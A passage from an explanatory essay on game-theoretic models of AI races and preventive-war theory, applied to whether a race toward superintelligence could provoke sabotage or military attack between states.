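| 100 | −47 | −50 | 0 |

Going first is better by 3 in both rows. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a rival goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each rival wants to deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 12 in the first row or 102 in the second. Tan calls the range between 2 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

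The size of the catastrophe matters again if one rival thinks it is the more careful of the two, but a larger catastrophe then adds to the pressure to hurry. Suppose a rival gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and the other's 40 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, going first lowers the rival's expected loss from 6 to 5, and that reduction covers the whole cost of deployment. The rival would therefore go first for almost any prize.

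Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that companies can race toward something they expect to be bad for them. In their model this happens once the market passes a critical size. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed and raises the risk. In Gan's model, where each newcomer brings its own computing power, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

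### Why more danger deters in one model and not in the other

Tan finds that a worse catastrophe does not discourage racing, but Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough hazard rules it out. They disagree partly because Tan varies the size of the catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is at each moment. The rivals in Tan's model respond somewhat to likelihood, because an unsafe system wins no prize. In the example above, both would hold back if the chance of a safe system fell below one in eight.

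The main difference is how the other side responds when one competitor holds back. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the other side will deploy anyway, which rules out the last column of the table, where the other side waits. If that column were possible, each rival would get 0 when both waited and −2 if it deployed while the other waited, so each would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait too. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can both end up waiting because each sees what the other is doing and can respond.

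Restraint also does more good in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader alone determines how far the frontier is above the safety threshold, so a leader that slows down makes both companies safer for a time even if its rival keeps racing. In Tan's model, a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys, so holding back protects nobody. Tan also assumes that the loser ends up with almost nothing, while a company that falls behind in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps earning money and can catch up.

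A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows both results in one small game. If the other side is building superintelligence, the chance of disaster is the same whether or not a player joins in, so it doesn't affect the player's choice, as in Tan's model. If the other side is pausing, a player that builds creates the danger itself. It should then hold back if the chance of disaster is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the player should hold back when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent.

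Tan's assumptions best fit the last moments of a race, when a rival is ready to deploy and nobody can stop it. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit the longer, earlier period when the companies can still adjust to each other. Tan accepts that a competitor with reliable evidence that its rival is far from deploying would go back to weighing the full harm of a catastrophe.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

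Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a state has a selfish reason to break a moratorium on superintelligence depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium often say that every state would have such a reason. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control, which is a catastrophe for both. Pausing is safe but makes a state less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

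Suppose the two states are equally capable and that small advantages usually decide the race. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 82 percent chance. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state stops gaining from racing against a paused rival once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state does better to pause even if the other races. Between those figures the states face a coordination problem, and each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's odds by less.

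The catastrophe does not cancel out here because restraint can still prevent it. A state that pauses while an equally strong rival races wins 18 percent of the time, and its system is then safe. If the states are unequal, so that one would win 88 percent of the time at equal speed, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, the stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.

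When both states pause in this model, one of them still ends up with perfectly safe superintelligence, whereas a real moratorium might leave both without it for decades. How attractive that is depends on what each government thinks of its present position, and the model omits this. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision, though they expect that over time a state might pause only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead.

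They argue that the conditions for a moratorium are closer to being met because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any leader thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. By Tan's reasoning, greater fear would change little if each government expected the other to go ahead regardless, and it could speed up a government that believed its own system was safer.

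## Why a state may fight before its rival grows stronger

In the models so far, a competitor worried about its rival can only change its own speed. A state can also attack. The theory of preventive war explains when a rational government might do so, starting from the question of why rational governments ever go to war.

### The puzzle of war

Because fighting destroys value, some peaceful deal should leave both sides better off than war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

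These splits make up the bargaining range. If one side's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, war is worth $50 to it and $10 to the other, so a deal should now give it between $50 and $90. The range has moved but is still $40 wide, the combined cost of the war. A strong state should therefore get better terms than a weak one without either having to fight. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why attacking would be better than a deal.

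Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. A quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. In principle, the two sides could have alternated kings or drawn lots, though Fearon accepts that customs of the time ruled out alternating. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a war over a throne is already a destructive lottery. Both sides would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds if they could trust the loser not to fight afterwards.

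### Bluffing

Private information is one reason rational governments may fail to reach a deal. If both sides in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split can give both that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

Russian leaders were almost certain in 1904 that they could beat Japan, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's, but could not use it to correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have dismissed a boast, and an explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them prepare.

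Better information could prevent a war like this one. The other reason deals fail is a commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that agree about their chances of winning.

### When attacking now is better than waiting

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. A payoff in the next period is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, the stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. In each period the rising state proposes a split, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the entire prize from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and a higher *p*₂ from the next period onward. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *K*, once.

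Let *p*₁ be 0.5, *p*₂ be 0.7 and *K* be 1. Attacking now gives the declining state an even chance of winning 10, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Attacking in the next period would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The rising state knows this, so in that period it will offer terms worth just 2, or 0.2 per period. To prevent an attack today, it can at most hand over this period's whole prize. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, which is less than 4, so it attacks.

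In general, the declining state attacks if war now is worth more than this period's whole prize plus the discounted value of war in the next period:

(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *K* > 1 + δ[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *K*]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives Fearon's condition for preventive war:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *K*(1 − δ)²

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, and (1 − δ)² is 0.01. The formula therefore predicts an attack whenever *K* is below 13. But the whole prize is worth only 10, so no sensible government would accept a loss of 12 for an even chance of winning it.

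The formula is wrong because it gives the declining state the value of a later war even when that value is negative, as it is when *K* is above 3. The state would then do better to give in and get zero. The correct value of waiting is 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 3 − *K*), where "max" means the larger of the two figures. Attacking now is worth 5 − *K*, so the declining state attacks only if *K* is below 4.

| Cost of war, *K* | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Value of waiting implied by the formula |
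|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −1.7 |
| 12 | −7 | 1 | −7.1 |

The correction matters most for very destructive wars. If *K* is above 4, the declining state will not attack, however much stronger its rival is about to become. Even if the rival were certain to win every later war, waiting would still give the declining state this period's prize, worth 1, while attacking would be worth less than 1. A more patient state would accept a somewhat higher *K*, but never one above its present chance of winning multiplied by the value of the whole prize (5 in this example).

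Governments can disagree about how large *K* is, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the value of the prize. The same casualties are a smaller cost to a government that thinks its survival is at stake than to one disputing a fishing ground. *K* also depends on the kind of attack. Sabotage that draws no retaliation may cost very little, while a nuclear war could cost more than any prize is worth, so much of the argument about attacks on AI projects is about whether they could stay limited.

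### Why the rising state cannot buy peace with promises

A deal would prevent the war in the example. The declining state needs terms worth 4 in total, so it has no reason to attack if it gets this period's prize, worth 1, and a third of the prize in every later period, worth 3 today. The rising state would keep two-thirds of every later prize, worth 6 today, while fighting now would be worth only 4 to it if war costs it 1 as well.

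But in the next period the rising state will be able to offer 0.2 instead of a third, and the declining state will accept because fighting will no longer get it anything better. Both governments can foresee this, so the promise is not credible even if the leader who makes it is sincere. The declining state would have no need to attack now if it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, because its rival could not then impose them. But it can't make that commitment credible either, since fighting would gain it nothing when the time came.

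Fearon emphasizes that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In his example of the 1991 war over Kuwait, Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it great leverage over a country that depended on that oil. The declining state also doesn't have to think its rival is wicked. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

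The rising state in Fearon's model drives the hardest bargain it can. Powell instead asks how much a rising state could promise and still be believed. In the example, the rising state will be able to get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting in the next period, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less. But a promise to leave its rival the other 4 could be believed, and the declining state needs only 3.33 from the next period onward to be satisfied. War is therefore avoidable if something holds the rising state to generous terms. By Powell's reasoning, war becomes unavoidable if it would cost each side less than about 0.7, because even the largest believable promise would be too small. If it would cost each side between 0.7 and 4, the outcome depends on how hard the rising state can be expected to press its advantage.

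This is why researchers look for ways to make promises hold after power has shifted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how an American government might make its promises hold if it acquired far more powerful AI than its rivals.

### Slow shifts and sudden ones

A large change in the balance of power need not cause a war if it happens gradually. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.7 over ten periods, rising by 0.02 in each. War is worth 4 to the declining state in the first period and 3.8 in the second. The rising state can keep the peace in the first period by giving the declining state 0.58 of that period's prize, because 0.58 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4. The declining state's share then falls to 0.4 by the end of the rise and to 0.2 afterwards. These final terms are the same as in the sudden case, but the declining state never has a reason to attack,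 because each period's prize is big enough to make up for that period's loss of power.

When the whole shift happened at once, the declining state would have needed 2.2 in the first period to prefer peace, but the prize was only 1. If war costs 1, the declining state attacks only when its rival's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to more than 0.57 in a single period. A more patient government will attack over a smaller jump, because it cares more about the terms it will have to live with afterwards. If δ, the weight it puts on the next period, is 0.95, a jump to 0.53 is enough.

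Powell's general rule is that war follows if the shift in power over one period, measured by what the rising state could get by fighting, is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. He prefers to measure war's damage as the fraction of the prize it permanently destroys, because a one-time loss hardly matters to a very patient state that expects to enjoy the prize forever. If the states are very patient and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.5 to 0.7, war follows if it would destroy less than a sixth of the prize. If that chance instead rises to 1, the limit is a third. In this version, too, no shift makes a sufficiently destructive war worth fighting.

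The same rule explains preemptive attacks. Suppose either side in the $100 example would have a 75 percent chance of winning if it struck first. Striking first is then worth $55 to each side, and no split of $100 gives both that much. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift of power in the rival's favor. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he finds no sign that they thought every possible deal would leave one side wanting to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to make other disputes harder to settle.

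A steady balance of power can also lead to war if it is expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model of this choice, if two very patient states together spend 15 percent of their resources on arms in every period, and a war would destroy 10 percent of those resources for good, at least one of them would rather fight than keep arming.

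### Why better information is not enough

In the worked example, both governments know the odds, the costs and each other's aims, and they still go to war, so more openness would not have helped. Powell argues that this is why explanations based only on private information get some wars wrong. In the 1930s the British were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions, hoping to satisfy him. As his aims became clearer, Britain became more willing to fight. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could not see "any way of accommodating him". If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more about Hitler's aims should have led to a settlement.

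Long civil wars are also hard to explain by each side's ignorance of the other's military strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of how strong the other is.

Historians have often pointed to preventive motives. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon does not think that fear of a rising Russia was enough to cause the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia. In his account, the fear made them more willing to risk a general war, and private information about who would fight also contributed much to its outbreak. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, also concludes that preventive motives rarely cause a war by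 themselves.

The theory treats each state as a single decision-maker, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. Powell shows that a ruling faction might choose war even when the balance of power between the two countries is not changing, because it expects to be more secure in office after a victory than after a compromise.

### Arming in the open and in secret

In Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state grows stronger whether or not it chooses to, as a country does when its economy grows. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm. A state that can decide whether to arm can be deterred from doing so, because arming takes time to increase its power and its rival can attack in the meantime. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, calls this delay their model's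 key innovation.

In the simplest version of the model, one state (the target) decides whether to pay for a weapons program that will strengthen it in the next period. Its rival may or may not detect the program, and then decides whether to offer terms or attack. An attack stops the program. Suppose the program costs the target 0.1, its success would shift 0.4 of the prize from the rival to the target, and an attack would destroy 0.2.

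If the rival can always see the program, it will attack whenever the target starts one, since it loses 0.2 by attacking and 0.4 by letting the target arm. The target knows this and does not arm. If an attack would destroy more than 0.4, the rival will not attack, and the target arms. Neither case leads to war, because the rival either deters the program or accepts it.

Hidden programs are more dangerous. If the target were certain to arm, the rival would attack even without evidence, and arming would be pointless. But if the rival would attack only on evidence because the target was certain not to arm, the target would be tempted to start a secret program. So the target arms some of the time, and the rival sometimes attacks without evidence. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's formulas to the numbers above. A mistaken war is one in which the target was not arming.

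| Chance that the rival detects a program | Chance that the target arms | Chance of attack when the rival sees nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | No wars |

In this model, the rival may attack a state that has no program because it knows that a state with one might look the same. These mistakes do not come from false alarms, since the rival never sees evidence of a program that does not exist.

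Better detection makes mistaken wars much rarer, but it hardly changes the overall chance of war until it is good enough to deter arming. Below that point, the target arms more often as detection improves, because a rival that trusts its intelligence is less likely to attack when it detects nothing. In this example, the threshold is a 75 percent chance of detection, where the chance that a secret program goes undetected (25 percent) multiplied by the gain (0.4) no longer exceeds the program's cost.

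Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The United States could not rule out that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its weapons programs. It attacked, and afterwards found no active nuclear program.

An attack may also only delay a program. In a longer version of the model, the target can start again a fixed number of periods after an attack, so the rival has to consider how long the delay would last. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that the rival would lose 0.2 in every later period if the program succeeded, that an attack would destroy 0.6, and that programs are easy to hide. Under Debs and Monteiro's formulas, a rival that can set the target back by only one or two periods lets the target arm, and there is no war. If the delay would be three periods or more, war becomes possible again. An attack that destroys equipment but leaves the target able to rebuild quickly is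 therefore less tempting, even if it is sure to succeed.

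## Whether an AI race invites attack

A preventive attack makes sense only if a rival is about to gain a lot of power quickly and an attack could prevent that without unbearable losses to the attacker. Some researchers think a race to superintelligence would meet both conditions, and others doubt one or both. Patell and Guest note that writers differ widely on how likely a preventive war is.

### Why a rival might attack

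*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that MAIM, the threat to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, already describes relations between the AI powers. AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, and governments would have two reasons to disrupt one. Its owner could dominate everyone else if the project succeeded, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Only the first reason involves shifting power. A government acting on the second would be responding violently to the hazard externality, the danger that another country's carelessness imposes on it.

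The paper distinguishes two kinds of dominance. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents, for example by revealing where their submarines are. "Subnuclear dominance" would leave those deterrents intact but might give its owner a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's critical infrastructure. Rivals could respond with anything from hacking that quietly degrades a training run to physical attacks on data centers. The paper considers this mutual threat of sabotage potentially stable, because a government that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

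Katzke and Futerman draw a more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. They are responding to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States must reach superintelligence first because whoever has it would dominate everyone else militarily. If that is true and other governments know it, China and Russia would have reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could hack it, or strike its data centers and chip factories with conventional weapons, and hope that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman think having these options short of nuclear war makes an attack more likely. They also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in such a game accept its premise that transformative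 AI is coming, which real governments may not.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and each weakens the case for racing. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might keep its progress secret, but it would have to hide its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Spying poses a similar problem, because the American lead shrinks if China can steal American research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

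In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will lose control of one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build. But this calculation leaves out the risk that building provokes an attack. If building also carried more than about an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would exceed 20 percent, and the government would be safer not building.

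Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a coordination game. In their version, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The payoffs are illustrative, and the amount of trust needed depends on them. If racing alone were worth 9, each country would have to think the other more likely than not to hold back.

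Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could use its lead to negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not attack before then. They say he also seems to assume that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China into accepting the rules or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

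A race could also lead to war because the two sides misjudge each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the bluffing that Fearon described with the Soviet Union, which reportedly flew the same fighter planes over its military parades more than once. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make such misjudgments more likely, since nobody can count it like planes or missiles and tests of what it can do are often wrong. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and a war could follow even if neither was growing stronger.

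### What a government would weigh

In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyze the decision to attack using four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarizes their reasoning in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

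The shift in power is most alarming if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to come quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

Whether a race invites attack also depends on whether an attack would work. If reaching AGI takes enormous computing clusters, destroying a few data centers might be enough. The study therefore suggests that countries spread out their data centers, harden them and build spares.

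An attacker has to believe that it can avoid a general war, because such a war could be as disastrous as the future it is trying to prevent.

Finally, leaders have to expect that the rival will attack them or make intolerable demands once it is stronger. A rival's growth does not always lead them to expect this. Britain, for example, did not go to war to stop the United States from overtaking it around 1900.

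An attack becomes tempting mainly when all four variables favor it, which is a demanding condition. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same two findings. The finding about monopoly is surprising because *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* are mostly about attacks by countries that have fallen behind.

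Fearon's model of preventive war suggests one reason a country with AGI might be more willing to attack than one that is behind. Suppose the whole prize is worth 10, and a country's chance of winning a war is about to fall by 30 percentage points. If the country is behind in the race, its chance might fall from 50 to 20 percent, and it will attack only if war would cost it less than 4. If it has AGI and is about to lose its monopoly, its chance might fall from 80 to 50 percent, and it will attack if war would cost it less than 7. The leader can accept a costlier war because it is likely to win.

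Clark points out a dilemma for government advisers. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better, but they are also the most likely to attack.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which limits what either could gain from better AI. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make an invasion far too dangerous. For the same reason, a country that grew very rich through AGI would gain little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers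 to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side that cares more can win.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need AGI to let it destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of those the rival launched. Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse such a strike. The defender can make it harder still by building decoys for its submarines and launchers, and by choosing at random where to send its forces, which no AI could predict without information about the choice. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer. Hacking the systems that control the weapons would probably disable them only temporarily, and a worried government can disconnect those systems from outside networks.

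A near-perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release them near ports in underwater drones. Ukraine has smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike airfields there. Russia is working on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

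If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how far power can shift. Suppose the country whose chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50 to 20 percent has nuclear weapons that guarantee it at least 40 percent of the prize, whatever happens on the battlefield. Keeping the whole prize this period and 40 percent of it afterwards is worth 4.6 today, while attacking now is worth 5 minus the cost of war. The country would therefore attack only if war cost less than 0.4, instead of 4, and a war with a nuclear power would surely cost more than 0.4.

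Fearon allows some exceptions. An AI that could control people's minds would change everything, though he considers this fanciful. Better targeting could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. If AGI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, states would build more weapons or change how they deploy them, which has its own dangers. But he is more worried that AGI will help terrorists and small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons.

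Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can say what superintelligence could not do. Fearon sees little value in trying to define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Their argument is a good reason to be humble about the limits of superintelligence, but it gives a government no particular reason to think that its own deterrent is about to fail.

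Subnuclear dominance is a harder case for Fearon, because a country that could shut down its rival's infrastructure at will might extort a great deal without invading. He answers that a nuclear power can resist demands on its vital interests by threatening to use its weapons. It might have to give in on lesser matters, but few governments would risk a nuclear war now to avoid such losses later. His argument does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

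### When leaders misjudge the threat

Leaders may not share Fearon's view of what AI can do. Enthusiasts have promised that AGI could bring irresistible weapons, invulnerability to attack, explosive growth and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. Mueller warns, in the same RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a leader who wrongly believed even some of this might attack.

Another contributor, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, thinks AI could transform the military situation in weeks or months. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and to set up channels for talking to each other. If a government believed that a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent, it might feel compelled to attack even on incomplete information. Because the same technology has civilian and military uses, each side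 might also assume the worst about the other's intentions.

A mistaken belief about the rival's AI would not be enough to cause an attack, however. A leader would also have to believe that the rival's future AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and that the rival would not answer an attack today with the nuclear weapons it already has. Fearon doubts that even a leader who thought AI had improved the odds of a disarming first strike would deliberately attempt one. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, which is a danger of preemption rather than prevention.

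Leaders might also underestimate superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but may also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control. Leaders will find it harder to dismiss now that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

Mueller thinks China's leaders might have no interest in attacking even if they took superintelligence seriously. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. Attacking would then make little sense, because it would disrupt the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI that belonged to a private company.

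### Whether sabotage would work

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but the two threats have different triggers. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack, while a bid for AI dominance would take place inside a rival's computers. According to Brundage, governments can roughly estimate a rival's computing power, because only a few companies make advanced chips and large data centers use a lot of electricity. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. A country may also run a data center on foreign soil, and a better algorithm gets more out of the same hardware.

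Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, say that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work similarly. So far the leading companies have used their computing power both to serve customers and to develop stronger systems, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's view.

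Commercial uses also weaken deterrence. In the Debs and Monteiro example of secret arming, a 75 percent chance of detection was enough to deter a program that cost 0.1 and would have gained 0.4. If customers paid for nine-tenths of the program, the state's cost would fall to 0.01, and deterring it would require a 97.5 percent chance of detection. An AI project that pays for itself is therefore much harder to deter than a nuclear bomb program, which earns nothing.

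The pace of AI progress affects both a rival's motive to attack and its opportunity. If AI improves gradually, the rival has time to organize an attack, but it has less reason to do so because it also has time to catch up. If AI suddenly starts to improve itself, the rival has a strong reason to attack but may not have time. Suppose sabotage takes three months to prepare and the leader's advantage becomes decisive two months after the first clear sign. A rival that waits for the sign will be too late, so it has to prepare in advance and perhaps strike on suspicion. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very rapidly. By then, however, an attack might no longer work.

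Sabotage may also only delay a project. If developers have kept copies of their models elsewhere, they can resume work on other machines after a data center is bombed. In the Debs and Monteiro example, a delay of only one or two periods was not worth an attack. Spreading out data centers therefore protects a project even if a rival can destroy any one of them. But tight security against theft tends to concentrate the work in fewer places, and Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make it more vulnerable to a single military attack.

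Skepticism about MAIM appeared soon after the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed changes that MAIM would need to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues cite both critiques and consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "compelling" but would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience is also central to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in which Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare defenses against AI-enabled attacks, whatever course the technology takes.

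Some states may still try sabotage because, as Mueller observes, a low chance of success is a poor deterrent if an attack costs almost nothing. Suppose a cyberattack costs $10 million and success would be worth $1 billion to the attacker. The attack is worth trying if it has more than a 1 percent chance of working. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the victim will trace the attack and do $2 billion of damage in return, the expected cost rises to $210 million, and the attack needs better than a 21 percent chance. The danger of sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether victims can identify the attacker, which Mueller expects to be difficult for covert operations.

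Secrecy helps a saboteur but makes deterrence harder. If hidden tampering causes a training run to fail, the developers may blame a software bug and start again. To deter them, the attacking government has to make its threat known and show that it can carry it out, which makes retaliation more likely.

An attack by one nuclear power on another could also escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that governments sometimes accept such risks, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Fearon's model allows both possibilities. Suppose a nuclear war would cost 100, ten times the value of the whole prize, and the weaker country will attack if its expected cost is below 4. A 5 percent chance of nuclear war would deter it, but a 2 percent chance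 would not. A government that believed its attack would stay limited might therefore go ahead even though it would never choose a nuclear war.

AI facilities could also come under attack in a war that started for other reasons. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Mueller notes that in such a war, either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken its opponent or force concessions, whether or not anyone feared superintelligence.

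### Whether speed or ambiguity is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the period before AGI arrives will be the most dangerous, because governments will know that something important is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. A quick transition that both sides can observe would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments avoid mistakes, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions.

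Brundage thinks speed is the danger. Besides deliberate attacks, he worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also thinks competition pushes companies and governments to use AI before they can do so safely, because they come to see being slower than a rival as intolerable.

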